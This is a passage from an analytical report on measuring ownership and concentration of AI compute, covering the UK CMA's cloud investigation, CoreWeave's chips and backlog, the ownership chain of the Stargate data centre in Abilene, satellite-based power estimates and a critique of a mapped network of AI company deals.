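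The published shares include some AI computing, because the companies could not always separate it out. The CMA understood the amount to be small in both revenue and megawatts. That was a reasonable judgement about 2023, the last year for which it published capacity shares, but the figures go out of date quickly. CoreWeave, which the CMA included under "Other" with at most 5% of world capacity, had 70 MW at the end of 2023 and 360 MW a year later.

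*The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK*, from the GW Competition & Innovation Lab at George Washington University, criticised the CMA for excluding accelerated compute while Oracle, Nvidia and AI start-ups were moving into the market. "Excluding" is too strong, since the CMA did assess how AI affected competition in the rest of the cloud. But the paper is right that the CMA's market shares would not reveal a newcomer whose growth came only from AI.

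Its data on new business have a similar gap. The CMA counted a customer as new in the year it first spent more than $100 with a provider. It acknowledges that a company that spends $200 in one year and $10 million in the next therefore counts as an existing customer in the second year. An AI start-up that tries out a cloud before training a large model there could be counted this way. Microsoft won the most new customers when the threshold was $100, $500 or $1,000, but AWS won the most when it was $10,000.

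### The companies' objections

Before the provisional decision, each of the three large providers criticised the CMA's early analysis in a way that suited its own position. AWS said the CMA should have counted the servers that customers run themselves, and that concentration had fallen since 2019. The CMA replied that the index AWS had calculated was stable for years and fell only in 2023. Google argued that Microsoft was growing fast and catching up with AWS.

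AWS also calculated that its share of data-centre capacity was no higher than the 10–20% range, whereas the CMA put it at 40–50% worldwide. The CMA measured the share against the combined capacity of the cloud companies that had sent it data, which slightly overstates every company's share. AWS measured it against research firms' estimates of data-centre power. If AWS had 45% of the CMA's total and 15% of the total it used itself, AWS's total would be three times the CMA's. AWS's total presumably includes many buildings that do not house public clouds.

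Microsoft proposed capital expenditure as a better guide to the future. In 2022 Amazon made 41% of the five largest providers' global capex ($52.7 billion), Microsoft 28%, Google 25%, Oracle 5% and IBM 1%. The CMA gave this limited weight, partly because one year's spending doesn't show a company's whole stock of equipment and partly because the money may have gone on GPUs for AI. Spending on GPUs is a reason to use the figure to measure AI capacity, though Amazon's figure also covers warehouses.

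CISPE (2025), a trade body for smaller European cloud providers, complained instead that the final report treated the issue as a dispute between giants and wrongly left Google out of further scrutiny. The investigation left Google out because it measured general cloud services, where Google is a distant third, but an inquiry into who owns AI chips would probably have started with Google.

### What followed in 2026

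The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the board decided not to open those cloud investigations for the time being. Both companies had offered to lower egress fees and make their clouds work better with rivals', and the board said it would review progress in six months (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). It chose instead to investigate Microsoft's business software from May, partly because Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing. The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision on cloud services a surprise and questioned whether the CMA was using its new powers enough.

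Lower egress fees may help businesses that want to use two clouds. They will not tell anyone how many AI chips either company has.

### Synergy's shares and why cloud revenue misleads

In Synergy's worldwide figures for 2025, Amazon had about 29% of cloud infrastructure revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,410 (841 + 400 + 169), which is exactly the cloud index that Akimitsu reports, so that index leaves out the other 38% of the market. If three more companies of about Google's size held the rest, the full index would be 1,892, just over the American threshold of 1,800. Google's nearest rivals are much smaller, so the full index is more likely to be a little above 1,410.

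The CMA's index for UK infrastructure is more than twice Akimitsu's, although both use Synergy's data. Part of the difference comes from which products are counted. When the CMA combined IaaS and PaaS, it could say only that the index was above 2,000, because many software companies sell PaaS. More of the difference comes from geography. Amazon and Microsoft together have 49% of Synergy's worldwide market, which includes companies such as Alibaba that sell mainly in China. In the UK, they had 60–80% of IaaS and PaaS revenue in 2024, according to the CMA's *Appendix E Profitability analysis*.

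Neither set of shares can be used as a measure of AI capacity. Suppose two cloud companies each earn $100 million a year, so they have equal shares of cloud revenue. One rents out storage and databases and owns no AI chips. The other rents out GPUs at $2 an hour each, and needs about 5,700 of them running all year to earn that much.

Cloud revenue also leaves out chips that owners use themselves. Meta owns about 11% of the world's AI compute but is not among the providers in the CMA's tables. Google has the most AI compute but comes third in cloud revenue, partly because many of its chips run its own services.

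Renting chips twice causes the opposite error, because revenue counts the same chips twice. If CoreWeave rents a group of GPUs to Microsoft for $100 million and Microsoft rents them on for $120 million, total cloud revenue rises by $220 million for one group of GPUs. Megawatts avoid some of these problems because they measure equipment directly, but the CMA's megawatt figures don't show whether a hall is full of GPUs or storage.

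### Estimating CoreWeave's chips from its power

CoreWeave almost exclusively rents out AI chips, so its electrical power is a much better guide to its AI capacity than Microsoft's or Amazon's is to theirs. The prospectus for its 2025 share sale gives its GPU count and active power at two dates.

| | GPUs | Active power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
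| End of 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |
| Added during 2024 | 197,000 | 290 MW | 1,472 W |

Dividing the added power by the added chips gives 1,472 watts per GPU. That is close to the 1,400 watts you get by doubling an H100's rated 700 watts to cover the power used by the rest of the data centre. CoreWeave's numbers are rounded. If the true increase in power was 10 MW higher or lower, the result would be between about 1,420 and 1,520 watts.

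Epoch AI extends the count to about 497,000 deployed GPUs at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's active power allows a rough check of that figure. At the end of September it was about 590 MW, 120 MW more than three months earlier, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a third-party summary. At 1,472 watts for each added GPU, 590 MW corresponds to about 406,000 GPUs. Reaching 497,000 by the end of December would take another 134 MW, slightly more than CoreWeave added in the previous quarter.

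The estimate's weak point is that it assumes new chips need as much power as old ones, when Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs draw more than the H100. If each GPU added in 2025 needed 2,000 watts, the same 590 MW would correspond to only 365,000 GPUs, and a fleet of 497,000 would need about 854 MW. For estimates of computing capacity, the error is partly offset because a Blackwell also does more than twice the work of an H100.

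Epoch AI also tests its model of the fleet against revenue. The model gives $4.93 billion for 2025, about 3% below the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This is good evidence that the estimate is not wildly wrong, but revenue depends on price as well as the number of chips. CoreWeave's reported revenue, divided by the average of its fleet sizes at the start and end of the year, comes to about $13,700 per GPU, or $1.56 an hour. A fleet 20% smaller that earned 25% more per chip would bring in the same revenue. The check is therefore more likely to reveal a 50% error in the chip count than a 10% error.

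CoreWeave's power and revenue figures both track chips in service, so they leave out chips that it owns but can't use until a building is finished. CoreWeave may have owned such chips in late 2025, when BitcoinMiningStock reported that delays at one outside data centre developer had affected the timing of CoreWeave's fourth quarter.

### Contracted future revenue

Cloud companies also publish the revenue they expect from signed contracts. CoreWeave reported a "revenue backlog" of $55.6 billion at the end of September 2025. The figure was $30 billion a quarter earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

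CoreWeave's backlog is evidence of demand for chips, but much of it was for chips the company did not yet have. At its 2025 revenue, CoreWeave would have needed almost 11 years to earn the $55.6 billion in its backlog, far longer than an AI chip is likely to stay competitive. Only 590 MW of the 2,900 MW of power it had contracted was active.

CoreWeave's definition includes "remaining performance obligations", the accounting term for contracted work not yet delivered, and other amounts that it estimates it will earn under committed contracts. All of these amounts depend on CoreWeave delivering the capacity on the agreed terms. In its quarterly filing of May 2026, CoreWeave (2026) states what share of the remaining performance obligations it expects to earn in each future period, but it lists these expectations as forward-looking statements, which are predictions that a company does not guarantee.

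To estimate how many chips a contract pays for, an analyst needs to know how long it lasts. In 2025, Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to about $14.2 billion. At $13,700 per GPU per year, that would pay for about 260,000 GPUs over four years or 173,000 over six. Newer GPUs rent for more, which would lower both numbers. Meta may also pay less than the $14.2 billion maximum.

### A few customers account for most of the backlog

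At the start of 2025, one customer made up about 85% of CoreWeave's backlog. The largest customer's share had fallen to about 50% by the middle of the year and about 35% by the end of September, according to BitcoinMiningStock. The largest customer may not have been the same company each time.

OpenAI was probably the largest customer in the September backlog. CoreWeave valued OpenAI's total commitments at up to $22.4 billion, including a new deal for $6.5 billion. That leaves $15.9 billion from earlier deals, or 53% of the $30 billion backlog in June, close to the reported 50%. The full $22.4 billion is 40% of the September backlog, somewhat above the reported 35%. That total may include services CoreWeave had already delivered, or optional amounts that the backlog leaves out.

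Meta's contract was worth up to 26% of the backlog. At their maximum values, the OpenAI and Meta contracts together made up about two thirds of it. CoreWeave had therefore become less dependent on one customer, but it still relied on a small group.

### Debt secured on chips

Borrowing is even harder to convert into a number of chips. The $2.3 billion loan that CoreWeave secured on its H100s in 2023 would have bought 66,000 to 85,000 GPUs at Epoch AI's estimated prices for that year, yet the company had only 53,000 GPUs of all kinds that December. The loan may also have paid for servers and networking, and CoreWeave may not have borrowed the full amount by then. A loan agreement that listed the pledged chips would be strong evidence of ownership, but the amount of the loan is evidence only that lenders accepted chips as security.

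As long as CoreWeave makes its payments, its lenders have no say over which models run on the chips pledged to them. Nvidia has a different kind of interest in CoreWeave, as both a supplier of the chips and a shareholder.

### When a large company rents from a small one

Epoch AI counts CoreWeave's chips, about 4.3% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, separately from the hyperscalers' chips, although Meta is one of CoreWeave's largest customers. Meta accounts for 26% of CoreWeave's backlog. If it had also used 26% of CoreWeave's chips, counting them as Meta's would shift about 1.1 percentage points of world compute from CoreWeave to Meta. The share available to the five companies would then be 72% instead of 71%, before subtracting what they rented to others. If they had rented all of CoreWeave's chips, their share would still be only about 75%.

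The effect on world totals is therefore modest, and Meta's contract may be mostly for chips that arrive later. The effect matters more to a start-up looking for GPUs. Suppose CoreWeave had promised 90% of its 497,000 GPUs to a few large customers for several years. A list of owners would still show an independent company with nearly half a million GPUs, but fewer than 50,000 would be available to new customers, so the list would make the market look more open than it was.

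### A capacity return for cloud providers

The CMA has shown that a regulator can collect capacity figures from competing companies. To measure AI capacity, it would need to ask every provider for more detailed figures in the same format.

| What each provider would report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| AI chips by model, all on the same date | Allows conversion to H100e and separates AI chips from ordinary servers |
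| Chips running, waiting for power and on order | Separates present capacity from future capacity |
| IT power and location of each site | Allows checks against permits, grid connections and satellite images |
| Legal owner of the chips, and who rents them from whom | Prevents double counting |
| Chips reserved for each large customer, with end dates | Shows how much others can still rent |
| Chips used for the provider's own products | Captures capacity that earns no cloud revenue |
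| Chips pledged to lenders | Identifies who could claim them after a default |

A common reporting date for all providers would matter more for AI chips than it did for revenue. According to the CMA's *Appendix D*, Oracle's figures follow a financial year that ends on 31 May, which could make its share slightly too high or too low. If CoreWeave added its 197,000 GPUs evenly through 2024, a count on 31 May would have missed about 115,000 of them, almost half of its year-end fleet.

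The form would also have to leave companies little room to choose their own categories. IBM and Oracle did not give the CMA revenue for each cloud service, and the CMA had to research some of the small providers' services itself. These gaps probably made little difference to the revenue shares, because those companies were small in the UK. Similar gaps could matter more in a count of AI chips, because Oracle is one of the five largest owners.

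Providers would object if the regulator published their customers' names and contract details. The regulator could keep those confidential and still publish the total number of chips, the top-five share and an exact HHI. It could also publish how much capacity was available to rent, which no public record shows.

Even if cloud providers reported all their chips, the data would miss chips that companies buy only for themselves, including those in Meta's own data centres and in many of SpaceXAI's. To cover these chips, the duty to report would have to apply to anyone who owns more than a set number of AI chips, whether or not they sell cloud services.

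## Who owns, finances and uses the Stargate data centre in Abilene

Outsiders can use public records to work out who owns and uses a data centre, even without a regulator's capacity return. A well-documented example is the data centre in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on data centres with its partners. One company owns the land, others own the buildings, and Oracle almost certainly owns the chips. OpenAI uses the chips but does not appear in the state's register of who owns and occupies the site. Satellite images help outsiders estimate how much compute is there.

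### Land and buildings

In 2021 Lancium, a Houston energy company, brought more than 800 acres at Abilene inside the city limits, and the city and county granted their first tax abatements in over a decade. Lancium owns the campus and has leased part of it to Crusoe, a developer that is building data centres there for Oracle, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). The city and county approved an expansion in June 2024 (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024) and amended the tax agreements again in 2025. The 2025 document is promotional because it is an application for an award, but the corporation helped negotiate the tax agreements and should know who owns the land.

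The best record of the buildings is the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas*, the register of large data centres that Texas exempts from sales tax. It lists an owner, an occupant and an operator for most of them. Abilene DC 1, LLC owns the first two buildings, and one entry also lists Lancium as an owner. Six companies, named Abilene DC 3 to Abilene DC 8, each own one of the other six. Oracle America Cloud Services is the occupant of all eight. Another Oracle company is among the operators, which the Comptroller defines as those who control access to the data centre.

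The first two entries in this register took effect in May 2022, but builders did not start clearing land for those buildings until May 2024. The effective date therefore shows when the site's tax status began, not when Oracle arrived.

Another state record lists a different owner for Building 3. Crusoe Energy Systems registered the building as its own in February 2025, with no tenant, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025). Crusoe may have listed itself as owner only because it was the developer. The tax register is better evidence of ownership because it lists a specific company for each building and the state has updated it since then.

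### Investors and lenders

Companies with names like Abilene DC 1 exist to hold a single asset, so a researcher needs to find out who controls them. A draft air permit, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Federal Operating Permit*, lists Abilene DC 1 at 255 Fillmore Street in Denver. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, by the environmental consultant Kaitlin Meszaros (2025), gives the same address for Crusoe Energy Systems.

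In October 2024 Crusoe announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure, for just over 200 MW at Abilene (Crusoe, 2024). In May 2025 it announced a second phase, which brought the venture to $15 billion and 1.2 GW (Crusoe, 2025). These capacities match two buildings and then eight, so the Abilene DC companies very probably belong to the venture. Its operating agreement would confirm this and show what percentage each investor holds.

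JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). If the loan is part of the $3.4 billion, debt paid for about two thirds of that phase. JPMorgan may no longer hold all of the debt, because arranging banks often pass much of a loan on to other lenders. The law firm's announcement also wrongly calls Stargate a federal government initiative. The state's building registrations for Abilene describe the work as privately funded.

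The venture's size, $15 billion, is a clue to who paid for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the electricity available to computing equipment. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and buildings, land and utilities for $12 billion. At those rates, Abilene's eight buildings, which total 824 MW, would have cost about $9.9 billion to build and $21.4 billion to equip. The venture could therefore have paid for the buildings, but not for the equipment as well.

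Building registrations are a poor guide to these sums. Crusoe put the cost of Building 3 at $292 million. The fit-out of Building 2 alone was to cost $384 million, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024). A later filing with the same department lists $6.3 billion for a tenth building only about one and a half times as large. The companies evidently include different items in the costs they report.

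### The power plant

Crusoe planned a 350 MW gas-fired power plant at the site, mainly to start up sooner and to provide backup power. Abilene DC 1 first applied for the operating permit. Ownership passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association on 24 June 2025, according to forms Meszaros sent to the regulator.

According to the forms, the new owner is not an affiliate of the old one, but the association's general counsel has a Crusoe email address and a Crusoe employee signed on the association's behalf. Most likely, the building companies share the plant through the association and Crusoe manages it for them. A list of the association's members would show whether this is right.

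The turbines roughly match Crusoe's figure of 350 MW for the plant. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes five turbines of 34.1 MW each, or 170.5 MW in total. Satellite images from September 2025 show five in place and five under construction, and ten such turbines would produce 341 MW. Estimating the data centre's size from its power plant would give a figure that is far too low, because most of the electricity comes from the grid. The plant may not keep a single owner, because Crusoe Energy Systems has applied in its own name to add generating equipment, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality.

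### The chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI says Oracle began delivering Nvidia server racks in June 2025. On 10 September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings "to the customer". The technology writer M.G. Siegler, summarising a press report, writes that Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and rent the chips to OpenAI.

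The tax register does not list OpenAI at Abilene, which is consistent with OpenAI renting from Oracle. The register does name AI developers that contract for a site themselves, and it lists Anthropic as the occupant at two other Texas data centres. It also lists financing companies elsewhere in Texas, such as Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV and Coreweave Financing DDTL V-V. No company with such a name appears at Abilene, but this is only weak evidence that Oracle owns the chips outright, since Oracle could lease them from a financier that never registered.

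| Link | Holder | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | Since 2021 | Documented by the city's development body |
| Buildings 1–8 | Abilene DC companies | Entries effective 2022–2025 | Documented in the tax register |
| Investors in those companies | Crusoe, Blue Owl funds, Primary Digital Infrastructure | October 2024 and May 2025 | Venture documented, link to the companies inferred |
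| Construction loan | JPMorgan as arranger | January 2025 | Documented for the first phase |
| Gas turbines | Campus association | 24 June 2025 | Documented in permit filings |
| Right to occupy the buildings | Oracle | By late 2026 | Documented, 15-year term reported |
| Chips | Oracle | From June 2025 | Inferred from company statements |
| Use of the chips | OpenAI | From about September 2025 | Documented by company statements, exclusive use inferred |

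These links apply only to the first eight buildings. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Microsoft has instead contracted for a second Abilene campus of 900 MW, as reported in Converge Digest's *Crusoe nears 5 GW of contracted AI infrastructure capacity*. The tax register has listed a ninth and a tenth building since June 2026, with their owners as the only occupants. They are probably part of Microsoft's campus, so an analyst who credited everything at "Abilene" to OpenAI would soon overstate its compute there. (OpenAI also uses other sites, so Abilene's total isn't OpenAI's total.)

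### From cooling units to chips

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and large AI data centres need cooling equipment outside the building to get rid of it. Epoch AI counts this equipment in satellite images with pixels of 30 cm or less. At Abilene, the images show rows of rectangular air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates each unit's capacity from its type, floor area and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas convert this to electrical power:

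IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and 1.4 for other companies.

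A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the first formula works. It has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power would be 210.5 ÷ 1.1 = 191 MW.

The remaining formulas convert power to chips, and chips to H100e:

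chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)

H100e = chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last number is an H100's peak 8-bit speed. One Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power. The Nvidia B200 chips in its GB200 servers are rated at 1,200 watts each, and Epoch AI uses a combined overhead factor of 1.74.

chips = 103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 49,300

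Each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100, so the building holds about 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's published figure is 127,000, based on roughly 50,000 chips. Eight such buildings total 1,019,000 H100e and 824 MW.

### Six estimates for the same building

Epoch AI has six figures for the total power of each Abilene building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 MW to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most consistent value.

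The choice is close to the bottom of the range, but other records support it. Eight buildings at 147 MW would need 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 gigawatts that Crusoe announced. The site's two substations, of 200 MW and 1 gigawatt, also total 1.2 gigawatts. At 190 MW per building, the campus would need 1,520 MW, more than the substations could supply without the gas plant.

The best confirmation of the IT power is Oracle's September 2026 statement that the six delivered buildings total 618 MW, exactly six times the 103 MW that Crusoe had reported for each. But Oracle is Crusoe's tenant and may have repeated Crusoe's design figure. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of how much power the buildings can supply, but weaker evidence of how much the chips draw.

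### How accurate the method has been

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates for typical sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If 103 MW were such an estimate, one Abilene building would probably have between 74 MW and 144 MW of IT power. Adding up eight buildings would not narrow the range in percentage terms, because they share a design and a mistake about one chiller would repeat in every building. The campus total could therefore be from about 730,000 to 1.43 million H100e.

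In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Its predictions were between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using this reference data, so the comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

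Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. That figure was implausible for a building of its size, and Epoch AI found the mistake. An error that produced an estimate of 300 megawatts instead of 200 would be much harder to notice.

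Some of Amazon's buildings cannot be measured by their visible cooling, because the company's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. A survey that relied only on visible cooling would therefore understate the share held by Amazon, one of the five largest owners of AI compute.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined the method at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published 300 MW. This range is accurate enough to tell a giant site from a medium-sized one but not to rank two similar sites. The test was not independent, because the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project. Images were more useful for catching false or outdated claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna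 said that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but images from late May and June showed builders still laying the foundations.

### When a building starts to count

Satellite images show when a building looks finished, but the chips inside may not start running for months. In April 2026 Epoch AI assumed that four Abilene buildings were operating. After Oracle posted that only 200 MW was in service, Epoch AI went back to counting two and moved its start date for the next two to late May, according to its *Changelog*. Even late May may have been too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that Buildings 3 and 4 were still offline in June.

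The site therefore had either 255,000 or 509,000 H100e that month. This roughly twofold uncertainty is larger than the factor of 1.4 in the power estimates, and it matters whenever an analyst compares two companies at a particular date.

Part of the total for November 2026 is also a forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 7 and 8 started operating on 1 November because, in March, Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had seven months before its expected opening. The latest satellite image on Epoch AI's page dates from July, and Oracle's September statement gave no date for these buildings. That statement supports 764,000 H100e of the total, and the other 255,000 depend on construction having kept to the earlier pace.

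### Hyperion, Colossus 2 and special-purpose vehicles

At Abilene, outside investors share ownership of the buildings, and Oracle appears to own the chips. Meta and SpaceXAI have used special-purpose vehicles to divide ownership differently.

Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture behind Hyperion, its planned data centre in Louisiana, and Meta would keep 20%. The venture's $27 billion budget covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections, but not the chips. Meta rents the whole site, initially for four years with options to extend, and has guaranteed part of the property's value if it leaves early. Meta therefore bears more than its 20% share of the risk that nobody else will want the site.

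Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Hyperion would eventually hold 5 million H100 equivalents. If Meta buys the chips itself, it would be a mistake to divide this compute according to ownership of the venture, which would assign 1 million to Meta and 4 million to Blue Owl's funds. The funds would own a share of the buildings but have no say over what runs on the chips.

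At Colossus 2, in Memphis, outside investors were to finance the chips themselves. According to press reports in October 2025, SpaceXAI was arranging a $20 billion vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to the company for five years. About $7.5 billion was to be equity, some of it from Nvidia, and the rest debt. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 2, which is the largest data centre in Epoch's database at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e.

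Epoch AI puts the cost of computing equipment at $26 billion per gigawatt, which implies that Colossus 2 needed about $32 billion worth. If the vehicle raised the full $20 billion and spent it all on this equipment, it would own about 62%, or 910,000 H100e. SpaceXAI would legally own the remaining 565,000.

| Site | What outside investors share | Company's share by legal title | Company's share under Epoch AI's rule |
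|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Buildings | Oracle: none of the buildings, probably all the chips | 100% of the chips |
| Hyperion | Buildings and long-lived equipment | Meta: 20% of the venture | 100% of the chips |
| Colossus 2 | Some of the chips | SpaceXAI: perhaps 38% of the chips | 100% of the chips |

Epoch AI's rule is better for estimating who can train large models, since SpaceXAI can use leased chips as freely as its own until the lease ends. Legal title matters more if SpaceXAI stops paying, or when the lease expires and someone has to decide where the chips go. A measure based on legal title would make compute look less concentrated among the technology companies without changing what any of them can do.

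Financing may be more concentrated than these separate vehicles suggest. Funds managed by Blue Owl have invested in both Abilene, which serves OpenAI, and Hyperion, which serves its rival Meta. A list of chip owners would not show that connection.

### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI has applied these methods to 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Its database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's operating AI compute. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rise of two percentage points since September is tiny compared with that uncertainty, so it does not show that coverage improved.

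The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI divides one estimate, the compute it finds at the sites, by another, the world total from its chip sales data. If the sites' share of the world's AI data centre power is the same as their share of compute, the world total would be 34 gigawatts at 46% coverage, 52 gigawatts at 30% and 20 gigawatts at 79%.

A concentration ratio calculated from the database would have this problem too. The five largest sites by power are Colossus 2, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, Abilene, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Together they have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28% of the total power of the sites in the database. On the same assumption, they have about 13% of the world's total, with a range of 8% to 22%.

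The missing sites are not a random sample either. Epoch AI looks for the largest data centres first and mostly limits itself to those opened in 2024 or later, so it leaves out older sites and many with less than 100 MW. Of the 99 sites, 37 are in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. American permits are often available online, but rules in other countries vary. To compensate, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad, and has studied some in detail, such as Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia.

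Small owners tend to have small sites, so the database probably overstates the share of the largest companies. It can still rule out extreme claims, such as that one company owns all the biggest data centres, because the five largest sites have five different owners.

The data-centre database can't fully confirm Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's chips, because the two datasets depend on each other. Epoch AI often infers the chips in a building from its estimates of what the owner has bought. It also bases its estimate of SpaceXAI's chips on that company's data centres, and its estimate of Amazon's chips partly on Amazon's data centres. To avoid circular reasoning, it infers the chips in a building only from the parts of the ownership dataset that don't depend on the data centres. SpaceXAI's ownership total does depend on them, so its agreement with the data-centre total doesn't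 confirm either figure.

### What official energy reporting adds

Official reporting could correct the bias towards large sites, and the European Union's rules are well suited to this. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power have had to report to a European database every year. Their reports identify the owner and operator and cover IT power, electricity use and water use, among other things. A single Abilene building has about 200 times the threshold power, so the rules cover far smaller sites than Epoch AI's satellite searches.

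However, the public sees only combined figures for each country and for the EU, so outsiders cannot calculate each operator's share of data-centre power. An official with access to the individual reports could calculate those shares, but not shares of AI compute, because the form does not cover the number or model of AI chips.

The US Energy Information Administration collects data on power plants, electricity sales and commercial buildings. Its annual power-plant survey is the most useful for ownership because it lists individual generators and their owners at grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more. It could therefore confirm who owns Abilene's gas turbines. The sales figures are much less helpful because they combine data centres with other commercial customers, such as offices and shops. The buildings survey covers only a sample, and the agency publishes only grouped results from it.

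It remains uncertain whether Oracle owns the chips at Abilene or rents them from a financier, which its purchase or lease records for the equipment would show. It is also uncertain how much of the site OpenAI has reserved, and for how long. Oracle's contract with OpenAI would show both.

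## Investments and contracts between AI companies

Oracle's contract with OpenAI at Abilene is one of thousands of agreements between AI companies. A company can use such agreements to influence how another gets its compute without owning any of the chips. Cen and colleagues have mapped these links from public documents, while company filings describe far fewer links in much more detail. A researcher can use the map to see which companies deal with each other, but needs the filings and contracts to find out how much money moved and what it bought.

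### How the researchers built the map

Cen and colleagues built software that searches Google for each of the 36 model developers on its starting list, alongside words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". For each month since November 2022, it runs each search once across the whole web and once on each of TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. This gives at most 60 results per organisation per month.

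A language model then processes each document in two separate passes and labels each relationship's type (such as investment, supply or ownership), its direction, and whether it is proposed, established or over. By October 2026 this had produced about 100,000 entries covering about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, the researchers keep only the 4,520 organisations that appear at least three times. They also merge entries from the same month that have the same two organisations, type and direction, which leaves about 37,500 links.

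To test the extraction, the researchers compared 50 random entries with the original documents. They confirmed 45, could not check four, and found one that called an established relationship "proposed". One error in 46 is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could still be above 10%. They checked the article title, both names, the type and the status, but not the direction of the link, which in an investment determines who paid whom. Because they sampled only entries the model had already produced, they could not measure how many relationships it missed.

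### Unequal, but not concentrated by the antitrust standard

Cen and colleagues calculate an HHI from each company's share of the links. They use a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows their values converted to the usual 10,000-point scale.

| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Equal-sized companies | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 200 | 51 | 80% |
| Investment | 2,020 | 120 | 83 | 73% |
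| Compute and hardware | 740 | 540 | 18 | 86% |
| Models | 1,204 | 360 | 28 | 85% |
| Data | 559 | 260 | 38 | 71% |

The researchers call the network "highly concentrated across metrics", but its most concentrated part, compute and hardware, scores only 540 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. American merger authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800.

Their other measures support the weaker claim that links are very unequally distributed. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies have the same number of links and 1 when a single company has them all, is 0.88 for compute and hardware. The top 10% of 740 companies is 74 companies, which is too many to call "a few". Both measures also depend on how many minor companies the search finds. Adding another 740 companies with one link each would raise the Gini coefficient but barely change the position of the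 largest companies.

The trend is also less clear than the researchers suggest. The number of equal-sized companies implied by the HHI has risen, which by their own definition means that concentration is falling, but they cite it as part of their evidence that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the top 10%'s share have risen since late 2023, but many small companies entering the data could explain that.

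### Why links say little about chips or dollars

The index gives each link the same weight, however much money is involved. Salesforce's part in a $450 million funding round for Anthropic counts as much as Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion. A link also counts again in every month in which a document mentions it, so Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in all 48 months of the dataset, even though Microsoft did not make a new investment each month.

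Press coverage therefore affects the result, even though 35 articles about the same link in one month count only once. A deal that journalists mention every month counts for more than a larger deal that they report once. About 80% of the monthly links each appear in only one document.

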